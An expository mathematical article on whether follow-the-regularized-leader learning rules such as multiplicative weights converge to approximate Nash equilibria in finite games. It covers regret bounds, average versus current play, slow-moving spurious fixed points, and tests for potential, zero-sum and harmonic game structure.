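# Does follow-the-regularized-leader learning converge to approximate Nash equilibria in finite games?

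## Finite games, the learning rule and approximate equilibrium

Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) is a family of rules for making the same choice repeatedly without knowing what payoff each option will give next. In every round, the player adds up the payoffs each option would have given so far and favors the options with the highest totals, while a penalty term keeps the shift gradual. The rules come from online learning, the study of decisions made in sequence, with feedback after each. They matter to game theory because the options may be moves in a game, and the payoffs may depend on other players who are also learning. If every player follows such a rule, play may settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. It may also cycle forever, or approach equilibrium too slowly to be useful in practice.

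### Games, mixed strategies and the equilibrium gap

A finite game has finitely many players, numbered i = 1, ..., N. Player i has a finite set of actions and a payoff function u_i, which assigns a number to every combination of actions, one action per player. Most of the examples here use a coordination game in which two players each choose A or B. Each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ.

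Players may randomise. A mixed strategy x_i gives each action a of player i a probability x_i(a), and the probabilities add up to one. Write x for the whole profile of mixed strategies and v_i(a; x) for what player i would expect to earn by playing action a for certain while the others stick to x. The expected payoff of player i is then a weighted average, as in the notation of Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*:

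u_i(x) = Σ_a x_i(a) v_i(a; x)

In the coordination game, if the other player chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for action A and 1 − p for action B.

A profile x is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy x_i′,

u_i(x) ≥ u_i(x_i′, x_−i),

where x_−i stands for the strategies of everyone except i. Since the payoff is an average over the player's own actions, the condition has a simpler equivalent: each action that a player uses with positive probability must earn at least as much as every other action open to that player. The coordination game has three equilibria by this test. Both players choose A, or both choose B, or both choose A with probability 1/3, at which point A and B are each worth 2/3. The two pure equilibria are strict, meaning that every player has exactly one best response. In the mixed one each player is indifferent, so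 it is not strict.

The equilibrium gap is the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone:

gap(x) = max_i [ max_a v_i(a; x) − u_i(x) ]

Only pure deviations appear in the formula because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of pure-strategy payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The gap is never negative, and it equals zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. An epsilon-Nash equilibrium is a profile x with gap(x) ≤ epsilon. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) writes the same condition as u_i(x_i′, x_−i) ≤ u_i(x) + epsilon for every player i and deviation x_i′. Epsilon is in units of payoff, so doubling all the payoffs of a game doubles every gap. An epsilon of 0.1 therefore means little without knowing the range of the payoffs.

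When both players of the coordination game choose A with the same probability p, the gap is (1 − p)(3p − 1) for p above 1/3 and p(1 − 3p) for p below it. The gap is zero at p = 0, 1/3 and 1. Between 1/3 and 1, it rises to a maximum of 1/3 at p = 2/3, then falls.

### Where the rule came from

The earliest precursor of FTRL is fictitious play, in which each player makes a pure best response to the opponent's accumulated past play. George Brown described it in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and a 1951 paper as a way to compute the value of a two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the bounds on the value given by each player's accumulated play converge to the true value. Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players update in turn, whereas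 nearly all the later literature has them update simultaneously. Robinson's proof covers both versions.

The order of updating can matter, as Berger shows with two players who start a coordination game on different actions. If they update simultaneously, each switches to the action the other has just left, so they mismatch again. In the game above, with payoffs of 2 and 1, the mismatch lasts two rounds before both play A. If they take turns, the second player matches the first.

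Best response to the past has a worse defect outside zero-sum games and against an uncooperative opponent, where it can earn much less than a fixed action. *Learning in games*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Farina (2024), gives a two-action example. The actions' payoffs are (0, 1/2) in the first round and then alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A player who starts with the first action and then always picks the leader, the action with the highest total payoff so far, earns nothing in any round, because the leader's next payoff is always zero. Playing either action throughout would have earned about half a unit per round.

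The remedy is to smooth the choice, as the statistician James Hannan did in a 1957 paper that few people read closely at the time. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) describes his strategy as a smoothed best reply to the distribution of the opponent's past moves, and the unsmoothed version as one-sided fictitious play. Hannan judged the strategy by what is now called regret, the shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight. Computer scientists rediscovered the idea in the 1990s.

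*Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) smooths the choice of leader by adding a random amount to each action's total before picking the leader. The expected shortfall over T rounds then grows only like the square root of T. Anagnostides and colleagues credit FTRL to this paper, although its algorithm has no penalty term. The version with a convex penalty appears in *Convex Repeated Games and Fenchel Duality* (Shalev-Shwartz and Singer, 2006), which shows that any strongly convex function (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) yields a low-regret rule. Its formulas are written for losses, so they carry a minus sign that disappears when the quantities are payoffs.

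### Scores, choice map and learning rate

FTRL keeps a score y_i(a) for every action, the running total of what that action would have earned. After round t each player does two things:

y_i^t(a) = y_i^(t−1)(a) + v_i(a; x^t)

x_i^(t+1) = the mixed strategy q that maximises Σ_a y_i^t(a) q(a) − h(q)/eta

The regulariser h is a strongly convex penalty whose minimum lies in the interior of the strategy space, and eta > 0 is the learning rate. The starting scores y_i^0 determine the starting strategy. If they are all zero and h is symmetric across actions, the player begins by mixing uniformly. The choice map Q maps scores to strategies.

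Eta sets the weight of the scores relative to the penalty. As eta goes to zero, the penalty dominates and the strategy stops moving. As eta goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes and the rule becomes follow-the-leader, which is fictitious play when everyone uses it. For any positive, finite eta, Farina notes that the strategy changes from one round to the next by at most eta times the size of the payoff vector, in norms suited to the regulariser. Multiplying all payoffs by ten and dividing eta by ten leaves play unchanged, so a learning rate, like an epsilon, is large or small only relative to the payoffs.

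Many theorems concern a continuous-time version, in which scores accumulate smoothly:

dy_i/dt = v_i(x(t)), x_i(t) = Q_i(y_i(t))

The learning rate drops out here because changing it only rescales time. Discrete FTRL with a fixed eta amounts to following this flow in straight steps of length eta. With small steps, it stays close to the flow over any fixed period, but errors can accumulate over long ones, so a theorem about the flow does not automatically apply to discrete FTRL.

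### The two standard forms

Take the negative entropy as the penalty, h(q) = Σ_a q(a) log q(a). To maximise Σ_a y(a) q(a) − h(q)/eta subject to the probabilities adding up to one, introduce a multiplier λ for the constraint and set the derivative in each q(a) to zero:

y(a) − (log q(a) + 1)/eta − λ = 0

Solving for q(a) gives a constant times exp(eta · y(a)), and the constraint fixes the constant:

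x(a) = exp(eta · y(a)) / Σ_b exp(eta · y(b))

This is the multiplicative weights update (MWU). With a constant learning rate eta, it can be run without keeping scores, by multiplying the current probability of each action a by exp(eta · v(a; x)) in each round and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. This shortcut fails if eta shrinks over time, because a lower rate reduces the weight of the entire history, not only of the latest round.

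On the alternating payoffs where follow-the-leader fails, MWU with eta = 0.5 assigns, in every round after the first, a probability of about 0.438 to the action with the higher payoff that round. It averages about 0.438 per round, while a fixed action averages 0.5. This gap shrinks as eta does, so guarantees of vanishing average regret need a learning rate that falls over time or that the player sets according to the length of play.

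In continuous time, differentiate the logarithm of x(a) = exp(y(a)) / Σ_b exp(y(b)). The first term contributes v(a; x) and the normaliser contributes the average payoff, which leaves the replicator dynamics:

dx_i(a)/dt = x_i(a) [v_i(a; x) − u_i(x)]

Biologists use the equation to model natural selection, with actions as types and payoffs as fitness. An action's probability grows at a proportional rate equal to the action's payoff minus the player's current average payoff. If both players of the coordination game start with the same probabilities, the equation reduces to dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3p − 1). Then p stays constant only at the three equilibria, 0, 1/3 and 1, and otherwise moves away from 1/3.

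Now take half the squared Euclidean length as the penalty, h(q) = ½ Σ_a q(a)². Completing the square turns the objective into a constant minus the squared distance between q and eta · y, divided by 2 eta. Maximising it means finding the point of the simplex, the set of all mixed strategies, that lies nearest to the scaled scores:

x = Π(eta · y), or x(a) = max(0, eta · y(a) − λ)

Here Π is the projection onto the simplex, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. As long as all actions keep positive probability, each round changes x(a) by the learning rate times v(a; x) minus the unweighted average of the player's action payoffs, with the subtraction done first.

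### Steep and non-steep penalties

The slope of the entropy becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero, so moving a small enough amount of probability onto an unused action always improves the regularised objective. MWU therefore never drops an action completely. Regularisers with this infinite slope are called steep. The Euclidean penalty has a bounded slope, and the max in its formula can set a probability to exactly zero after finitely many rounds and later make it positive again.

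Flokas and colleagues point out that with a steep regulariser in continuous time, the current mixed strategies determine future play, so one can study the dynamics directly in strategy space, as the replicator equation does. With a non-steep regulariser, the current strategies are not enough to predict future play, because two players may both play A with probability one but have very different scores. If payoffs then reverse, one player will move away from A much sooner than the other.

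FTRL with a Euclidean penalty can respond much more slowly to a change in payoffs than projected gradient ascent. Suppose eta = 0.5 and a player receives payoffs (1, 0) for 100 rounds, then (0, 1). The first action's score leads by 100 when the payoffs change, and FTRL keeps playing that action with probability one until the lead falls below 2, which takes 99 rounds. Projected gradient ascent updates the current strategy and keeps no scores, so it puts probability 0.25 on the second action after one round. The two methods produce the same strategies while play stays in the interior of the simplex, but can differ once it reaches the boundary. For steep regularisers with a constant learning rate, FTRL and the corresponding method, mirror descent, always produce the same strategies.

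MWU is just as slow to switch actions in this example, because the probability it gives the second action has shrunk to about e^−50. Anagnostides and colleagues use a sequence of this kind to show that FTRL can almost stop changing at a strategy that is a very poor reply to current payoffs. Strategies that barely change therefore don't guarantee a small equilibrium gap, so the gap has to be computed.

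### One round by hand

Both players of the coordination game start at (0.5, 0.5) and run MWU with eta = 0.5. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, A has an expected payoff of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and B has 0.5. These become the scores, and multiplying them by eta gives 0.5 and 0.25. The exponentials are 1.649 and 1.284, so the new probability of A is 1.649 / 2.933, about 0.562.

The common payoff has risen from 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 to 2 × 0.562² + 0.438², about 0.824, so both players are better off. But the gap has also grown. At the start, a player who switched to A for certain would have earned 1, a gain of 0.25. After the update, the same switch earns 1.124, a gain of about 0.30. This happened because each player's move towards A increased the other's gain from switching by more than the other's own move reduced it. Six more rounds give the following results.

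| Round | Probability of A | Common payoff | Equilibrium gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.824 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 0.644 | 0.956 | 0.332 |
| 4 | 0.743 | 1.169 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.842 | 1.443 | 0.241 |
| 6 | 0.920 | 1.698 | 0.141 |
| 7 | 0.965 | 1.864 | 0.066 |
| 8 | 0.986 | 1.945 | 0.027 |

The common payoff rises in every round, but the gap grows for two rounds before it shrinks. Someone who stopped at round 3 and looked only at the gap would conclude that learning was failing. The common payoff is the better guide in this game because it is a potential function, meaning that when one player changes strategy, it changes by the amount that player gains.

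The gap under MWU keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, because B always has some probability. The Euclidean rule with the same eta gives 0.625, 0.844 and then exactly 1 on the third update. With a steep regulariser, play can approach a pure equilibrium but never reach it exactly, so the practical question is whether play reaches an epsilon-equilibrium.

### The question

Given a finite game, a regulariser, a starting profile x^1, a learning rate eta and a tolerance epsilon > 0, is there a round T such that gap(x^t) ≤ epsilon for every t ≥ T, and if so, how large is T?

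The condition "for every t ≥ T" matters because the gap can start small and then grow. Suppose both players of the coordination game start with probability 0.34 on A, just above the mixed equilibrium at 1/3. The gap is 0.013, well inside a tolerance of 0.05. With eta = 0.5, the gap stays within the tolerance for five rounds, exceeds it in the sixth, and climbs past 0.3 before play converges to A. If the players start at 0.33, they converge to B instead. If they start at exactly 1/3, they never move and the gap stays at zero, but even a tiny arithmetic error would push them away from the equilibrium.

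## Deciding what should converge: average play, current play and the gap

The last section ended with the question of whether current play, meaning the strategies in use, reaches a gap below epsilon and stays there. The classical guarantees for FTRL concern the total payoff that each player collects. They lead to a Nash equilibrium only for average play, and only in some games. A theorem stating that FTRL "converges" can therefore mean several things, so we should settle which one is meant before looking at any particular game.

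### The regret bound

A player's regret after T rounds is how much more the best single action would have earned against the same play by the others:

Reg_i(T) = max_a Σ_t [ v_i(a; x^t) − u_i(x^t) ], summed over t = 1, ..., T

A learning rule has no regret if its average regret, Reg_i(T)/T, has a limit of at most zero whatever the opponents do. Regret can be negative because a player who changes actions at the right moments can do better than any fixed action.

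For MWU with payoffs in [0,1], the bound takes a few lines. Let W_t be the sum of exp(eta · y^t(a)) over the player's m actions, with all scores starting at zero, so that W_0 = m. In round t, W grows by the factor Σ_a x^t(a) exp(eta · v_i(a; x^t)). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, caps the logarithm of this factor at eta · u_i(x^t) + eta²/8. Adding up the rounds gives

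log W_T ≤ log m + eta Σ_t u_i(x^t) + eta² T/8

On the other side, log W_T is at least eta times the largest score, which is what the best fixed action would have earned. Rearranging,

Reg_i(T) ≤ (log m)/eta + eta T/8

The first term is the regret from starting at an even mix, and the second is the regret from moving in discrete steps. In continuous time the second term disappears, and total regret never exceeds the range of the penalty (its largest value minus its smallest). *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) takes this result from earlier work. For other regularisers the discrete bound has the same form. Anagnostides and colleagues state it as R/eta plus eta times the sum of squared payoff norms, where R is the range of the penalty. With the Euclidean penalty, the squared norm of m payoffs in [0,1] can be as large as m, so the bound with tuned eta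 grows with the square root of m, compared with the square root of log m for entropy.

The two terms of the MWU bound balance at eta = √(8 log m / T), which gives a regret of at most √(T log m / 2). This choice requires knowing T in advance. A player who doesn't know T can use the decreasing rate eta_t = 2√(log m / t), and *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) shows that regret is then at most √(T log m) at every T. Hedge is another name for MWU. No algorithm can improve on this order of growth against arbitrary payoffs. With a rate fixed at 0.5, as in the examples so far, the bound on average regret never falls below 0.5/8, or 1/16.

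### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose we pick one of the T rounds at random and draw every player's action from that round's strategies. Player i's expected payoff is then the average of u_i(x^t) over the T rounds, while committing in advance to action a would earn the average of v_i(a; x^t). By the definition of regret, committing gains at most Reg_i(T)/T. So if every player's average regret is at most epsilon, nobody can gain more than epsilon by committing to one action in advance, and the history of play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This holds in finite games with any number of players. If average regret goes to zero, the history approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria but, as *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) points out, not necessarily any one point in it.

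Two-player zero-sum games allow a stronger conclusion. Let x̄ be the pair of average strategies, each player's taken separately. The payoff of a fixed action is linear in the opponent's strategy, so its average over the rounds equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. The definition of regret then becomes

max_a v_1(a; x̄) = average of u_1(x^t) + Reg_1(T)/T

max_b v_2(b; x̄) = average of u_2(x^t) + Reg_2(T)/T

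Add the two lines. The average payoffs cancel, because the game is zero-sum, and the right side is just the sum of the two average regrets. Since u_1(x̄) + u_2(x̄) is also zero, the left side is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from x̄. Neither gain is negative, so

gap(x̄) ≤ [Reg_1(T) + Reg_2(T)]/T

In *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) trace the result to Freund and Schapire (1999) and note that a long line of game-solving programs relies on it.

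Suppose each player has 10 actions and payoffs lie in [0,1], with the two players' payoffs always summing to one (the results for zero-sum games still apply). With the tuned rate, the gap of average play is at most √(2 log 10 / T). This reaches 0.01 after 2 log 10 / 0.0001 rounds, about 46,000, with eta = 0.02. The falling rate doesn't require knowing the horizon but needs twice as many rounds, about 92,000. The looser analysis in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has eta T/2 in place of eta T/8, which would raise the tuned-rate figure to 184,000. An epsilon of 0.1 needs only about 460 rounds. If payoffs range over [0,10] instead, a gap of 0.01 is ten times stricter relative to the range, and guaranteeing it takes 4.6 million rounds.

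The argument extends to some games with many players. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the players sit at the nodes of a network, each plays a two-player game with every neighbour using the same mixed strategy against all of them, and all payoffs add up to zero. A fixed action's payoff is then a sum of terms, each linear in one neighbour's strategy, so both steps of the proof still hold. The gap of average play is at most the sum of all the average regrets. For ten players with ten actions each and each player's total payoff in a range of one, the tuned rate guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 1.15 million rounds. Cai and Daskalakis, in *On minmax theorems for multiplayer games*, proved that no-regret learning converges in these games, and Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, showed that coarse correlated equilibria collapse to Nash equilibria. Unlike in two-player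 zero-sum games, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, and strategies from different equilibria need not form an equilibrium together. Average play can therefore come close to the set of equilibria without settling on one.

For average play to converge to equilibrium, the game also has to stay fixed. Fiez and colleagues took Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one wins a unit if the coins match and the other wins it if they differ, and multiplied the payoffs by a sine wave. The even mix is an equilibrium at every moment. Under the replicator dynamics, play moves along a path for the first half of each period and retraces it in the second half. No probability can change faster than 2 per unit of time, so if a player starts with 0.9 on heads and the period is 0.4, the average probability of heads stays at 0.7 or more forever. The linearity step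 fails because the average payoff of a fixed action depends on when the opponent played each action. Average payoffs still converge to the average value of the game.

### Why the argument stops short elsewhere

In a two-player game that is not zero-sum, the same algebra gives, for each player,

gain from deviating at x̄ = Reg_i(T)/T + [average of u_i(x^t) − u_i(x̄)]

The term in brackets measures how much a player earned from the correlation between the players' moves. The two players' terms cancel in a zero-sum game but not in general. Take the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, and let the players alternate between both choosing A and both choosing B. Each earns 1.5 on average, while the best fixed action, A, would have earned 1, so average regret is −0.5. The average strategies are even mixes, which pay 0.75 when played independently, so the bracket is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. The gap of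 average play is therefore −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, although neither player has positive regret. With three or more players, the linearity step usually fails too, because the payoff of a fixed action depends on products of the opponents' probabilities.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be much further from sensible play than this. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) showed that it can rest entirely on strictly dominated actions, those that some alternative beats whatever the others do. For example, suppose two players each pick the number 1 or 2 and decide whether to accept a bonus of 0.1. Matching numbers pay each player 1 and different numbers pay 0. The bonus is added either way, so refusing it is strictly dominated. Suppose both players always refuse the bonus, and both pick 1 in half the rounds and 2 in the other half. Each earns 1 per round. A player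 who instead always picked 1 and took the bonus would average 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so neither player has any regret, even though each forgoes 0.1 in every round. The example works for any bonus up to 0.5.

FTRL would not play like this for long. Suppose the score of action a trails the best score by L. Moving all of a's probability to the leading action would raise the score part of the FTRL objective by x(a) · L and raise the penalty part by at most R/eta. The strategy x is already the maximiser, so the move cannot pay, which means

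x(a) ≤ R/(eta · L)

Anagnostides and colleagues use this bound to analyze FTRL in potential games. An action that earns at least δ less than some alternative in every round trails it by at least δt after t rounds, and its probability shrinks to zero. Dominated actions are therefore more a weakness of the no-regret criterion than of FTRL. FTRL can still fail to reach equilibrium in other ways. In a 2010 example by Daskalakis and coauthors, MWU does not converge to a Nash equilibrium (cited in Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026, *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization*).

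### Faster regret rates

No rule can beat the √T rate against arbitrary payoffs. In a game, however, the payoffs come from other learners whose strategies change gradually, so the latest round's payoffs are a fair prediction of the next round's. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015) used this in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* to analyze optimistic FTRL, which counts the latest payoff vector twice. If all N players use it with eta = 1/(2(N − 1)), the sum of their regrets never exceeds 2N(N − 1)R, regardless of the number of rounds. For two players with ten actions each and the entropy penalty, this bound is 4 log 10, or about 9.2. In a zero-sum game, it guarantees that average play has a gap below 0.01 after about 920 rounds, compared with 46,000 for ordinary FTRL.

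In general games, bounding the sum of the players' regrets is not enough, because one player's large negative regret can offset another's positive regret. Each player's own regret has to be small. Syrgkanis and colleagues reduced it to order T^(1/4), and Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich reduced the dependence on T to log⁴ T in 2021. Soleymani and colleagues (2025) reached log T in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* by slowing down any player whose regret becomes very negative. Ha (2026) reached log T by a different method in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. In 2026, *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* presented a rule that keeps every player's regret below a constant independent of T in every finite game, and Soleymani and Piliouras found a simpler one based on regret matching instead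 of FTRL.

Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, achieve constant regret with an optimistic MWU whose learning rate adapts to the player's own results. They adapt the rate because, although the regret of optimistic MWU with a fixed rate also stops growing with T, it can level off at a value exponential in the product of the number of players and the number of actions.

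A bound with a better rate can still require more rounds if its constants are larger. For two players with ten actions each and payoffs in [0,1], the table gives the number of rounds after which each bound guarantees that no player can gain more than 0.01 by committing to one action in advance.

| Rule | Bound on each player's regret | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MWU, tuned rate | √(T log m / 2) | 11,500 |
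| Optimistic FTRL (Syrgkanis and colleagues) | (log m + 4) √(N − 1) T^(1/4) | 5,400 |
| Optimistic regret matching (Soleymani and Piliouras) | 96 √N (2 + log m) | 58,400 |
| Adaptive optimistic MWU (Ha and Luo) | 5120 √N log m | 1,670,000 |

The bound for optimistic regret matching is better than the bound for plain MWU only when the tolerance is below about 0.002, and the bound for optimistic FTRL is better than MWU's only below about 0.000008. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual play may do much better. Outside the zero-sum classes, all of this work speeds up convergence to coarse correlated equilibrium but doesn't bring average play closer to a Nash equilibrium.

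### Last, best and average iterates

As play goes on, the gap can shrink for the last iterate x^T, which is the current profile, for the best iterate, which is the profile with the smallest gap among x^1, ..., x^T, or for average play x̄. Suppose the players of Matching Pennies cycle through the four pure profiles. In every round the loser could have gained 2 by switching, so the last and best iterates always have a gap of 2, while average play is exactly the equilibrium after every fourth round. FTRL does something similar in zero-sum games, where its current play cycles instead of settling.

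The best iterate can also have a far smaller gap than the typical one. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...* (2025) studies optimistic MWU in zero-sum games with two actions per player. The last iterate converges in these games, but it can take arbitrarily long. The best iterate's gap shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6), while the mean gap over all rounds has no polynomial rate. Ignoring constants, T^(−1/6) reaches 0.01 only after 10^12 rounds. Using the best iterate also requires identifying it. Each player can compute their own gain from deviating, but finding the round with the smallest gap requires comparing all players' gains.

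Which of the three matters depends on the purpose. A program that uses FTRL to solve a zero-sum game can output the average strategies, so the cycling doesn't matter. The average is of little use for predicting what learners will do, since they may never play it.

### If play converges, the limit is a Nash equilibrium

Current play has one general guarantee, and it is conditional. If x^t converges to a point x*, then x* is a Nash equilibrium.

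Suppose x* were not a Nash equilibrium. Then some player i plays an action a with probability x*_i(a) > 0 even though another action b would earn δ more against x*. Payoffs depend continuously on the strategies, so from some round on, b earns at least δ/2 more than a in every round. The gap between their scores therefore grows without limit. By the inequality x(a) ≤ R/(eta · L), the probability of a goes to zero, which contradicts x*_i(a) > 0.

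The proof works for both steep and non-steep penalties, provided R is finite, and for learning rates that fall more slowly than 1/t. Anagnostides and colleagues prove the statement for potential games and remark that it extends to any no-regret rule in any finite game. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) has the same result for continuous-time FTRL with random noise, so imperfect observation of payoffs does not create limits that aren't Nash equilibria either.

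The result applies only if play converges, so it does not cover play that cycles. The proof also gives no time by which play must converge, so play that has not moved for a thousand rounds may still not have converged.

### Play that only seems to have settled

A program that halts when the strategies stop moving would halt too early in the earlier example, where a player's payoffs switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1) after 100 rounds. Under MWU with eta = 0.5, no single update changes either probability by as much as one in a million for more than 70 rounds after the switch. Anagnostides and colleagues call such a state a spurious fixed point. They contrast FTRL with mirror descent under a smooth penalty, for which small movement implies a small gap.

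This happens because a Nash equilibrium depends on current payoffs, while FTRL responds to accumulated ones. An action that now earns d more per round but trails by L in total score needs about L/d rounds to catch up. In the example, L is 100 and d is 1, so catching up takes about 100 rounds, as long as it took to build the lead. In a game, one player's delay gives leads time to build up among the other players' actions, and in some potential games the delays compound until they are exponentially long.

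Outside finite games, the delay can last forever. In work on constrained optimization, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) construct a smooth objective on which continuous-time FTRL with the Euclidean penalty improves steadily while its gap stays above a positive constant. Two coordinates move along an oscillating path ever more slowly. The others stay at zero because their accumulated gradients are negative, even though at any late time moving at least one of them would improve the objective. The construction needs an objective that cannot be written as a power series near the path's limit points. The potential of a finite game is a polynomial, and for that case they prove that Euclidean FTRL converges to a Nash equilibrium. A rising potential alone is therefore not evidence of a small gap, and a proof of convergence has to use more of the game's structure.

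### A checking routine

The safe course is to compute the gap directly. This takes little extra computation, because FTRL already uses the payoff v_i(a; x^t) of every action in every round, and the gap depends only on these payoffs and the current strategies.

1. In each round, record the gap of the current profile and the gap of the average strategies so far. Movement of the strategies, regret and total payoff are no substitute for either.
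2. When the current gap first falls below epsilon, keep going for at least as many rounds as have already passed. FTRL's delays grow with its history, so fifty quiet rounds mean something at round 50 and almost nothing at round 10,000.
3. If play stands still with a large gap, find the actions that now earn more than the player's current strategy and compute L/d for each. The shortest of these times is roughly when play will move again if nothing else changes, and the window has to extend well beyond it.
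4. Repeat from several starting points, and vary the initial scores, not only the strategies, if the regulariser is non-steep. Include some starts that are not even mixes. In Matching Pennies, players who start from the even mix sit at the equilibrium with a gap of zero forever, and from any other start MWU moves away from it. Starts that lie close together can also lead to different equilibria, as in the coordination game.

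If the gap for current play stays small over long windows from every starting point, that is good evidence, though not proof, that play settles. If the gap shrinks only for average play, the game may be zero-sum or close to it, and the result is enough only if average strategies are an acceptable answer.

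## Working out what kind of game is being played

The routine at the end of the last section needs a run of play, but you can often tell what to expect from the payoffs alone, because FTRL settles in some kinds of game and cycles in others. The checks below all use the gains each player would get, at each pure profile (one definite action per player), by switching to each other action while the other players' actions stay fixed. The checks that need the least computation come first, and an early result can make a later check unnecessary.

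| Check | Work for N players with m actions each | Two players, ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equilibria | N(m − 1) gains at each of m^N profiles | 1,800 gains |
| Exact potential | N(N − 1)/2 · (m − 1)² · m^(N−2) four-step cycles | 81 cycles |
| Zero-sum after rescaling (two players only) | the same cycles | 81 ratios |
| Harmonic, equal weights | one sum per profile | 100 sums |
| Harmonic, unknown weights | a linear program | 100 equations, 20 unknowns |
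| Split into two parts | a linear system | 100 unknowns |

All of this is nearly instant for small games. In large games, the obstacle is the size of the payoff table, which has N · m^N entries, or 10^11 for ten players with ten actions each. Knowing a large game's structure helps. For example, congestion games, in which the payoff from using a road or a server depends only on how many players use it, are always potential games.

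### Strict equilibria

At each pure profile, look at the gains from all unilateral switches. If every one is negative, the profile is a strict equilibrium.

Strict equilibria are the only points that attract all nearby play under FTRL. Without one, current play has no stable point to converge to, although average play may still converge. A game with a strict equilibrium cannot be harmonic. A large game with random payoffs has at least one pure equilibrium with probability close to 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

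### The four-cycle test for a potential

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that a game has an exact potential if and only if a certain sum is zero for every choice of two players, two actions for each, and fixed actions for everyone else. The first player switches actions, then the second switches, then the first switches back, then the second switches back. The sum is the total of the moving player's payoff changes over these four steps.

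If a potential exists, each gain is a change in the potential, so the gains around any cycle sum to zero. Conversely, if the gains around every four-step cycle sum to zero, then any two paths between the same profiles have the same total gain. A potential can therefore be defined by setting it to zero at one profile and, at every other profile, to the total gain along any path from the first.

In the coordination game, starting from (A, A), the gains are −2, +1, −1 and +2, which sum to zero. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that FTRL with a small enough learning rate never lowers the potential of such a game.

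### Zero-sum after rescaling

With two players, the same cycles answer another question. For actions a, a′ of player 1 and b, b′ of player 2, let

k_i = u_i(a, b) − u_i(a′, b) − u_i(a, b′) + u_i(a′, b′)

The sum around the cycle is k_2 − k_1, so the game has a potential when k_1 = k_2 in every cycle. If instead k_1 = −k_2 in every cycle, the game is zero-sum after a shift, which adds to a player's payoffs an amount that depends only on the opponent's action. A shift adds the same number to all of the player's scores, so it doesn't change FTRL's choices.

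We can also rescale one player's payoffs, which under FTRL amounts to changing that player's learning rate. We then check whether k_1 = c · k_2 with the same constant c in every cycle. If so, the rescaled game is a potential game when c is positive and a zero-sum game when c is negative.

FTRL need not cycle in a zero-sum game. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, give a two-action example in which player 1 gets 1 or 0 from the first action and 0 or −1 from the second, so the first is always better by 1. This game has k_1 = k_2 = 0 and is both a zero-sum game and a potential game, and FTRL converges in it. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) identifies a class of games that are equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game.

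With three or more players, the zero-sum condition barely restricts the game, because adding a passive player who receives minus the total of everyone else's payoffs makes any game zero-sum. The useful version of the condition is the zero-sum polymatrix game described earlier.

### The harmonic condition

A game is harmonic if there are positive weights μ_i(b), one for each action b of each player i, such that at every pure profile a

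Σ_i Σ_b μ_i(b) [u_i(b, a_−i) − u_i(a)] = 0

Candogan and colleagues introduced the condition with all weights equal to one. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) gives the weighted form for losses, which is restated here for payoffs. Testing the condition with equal weights takes a single sum per profile. If the weights are unknown, a linear program can search for a positive solution, because the condition is linear in the weights.

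At a strict equilibrium every gain is negative, so no positive weights can make the sum zero. A game with a strict equilibrium therefore cannot belong to the class.

The weights also reveal an equilibrium. Divide each player's weights by their total m_i, and call the resulting mixed strategy q_i. The condition then says that, whatever profile x is played,

Σ_i m_i [u_i(q_i, x_−i) − u_i(x)] = 0

If everyone except player i uses q, all the other terms vanish, so player i earns the same from every strategy, and q is a Nash equilibrium. With equal weights, q is the profile in which everyone plays each of their strategies with equal probability.

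If Matching Pennies is changed so that the matcher wins 3 from the other player, instead of 1, when both play heads, the game fails the equal-weight test. At the profile (heads, tails), the matcher would gain 2 by switching and the other player would lose 4, so the changes sum to −2. If switches to tails get weight 2 and switches to heads get weight 1, the sum becomes 2 · 2 − 4 = 0, and the other three profiles balance as well. In equilibrium, both players play heads with probability 1/3.

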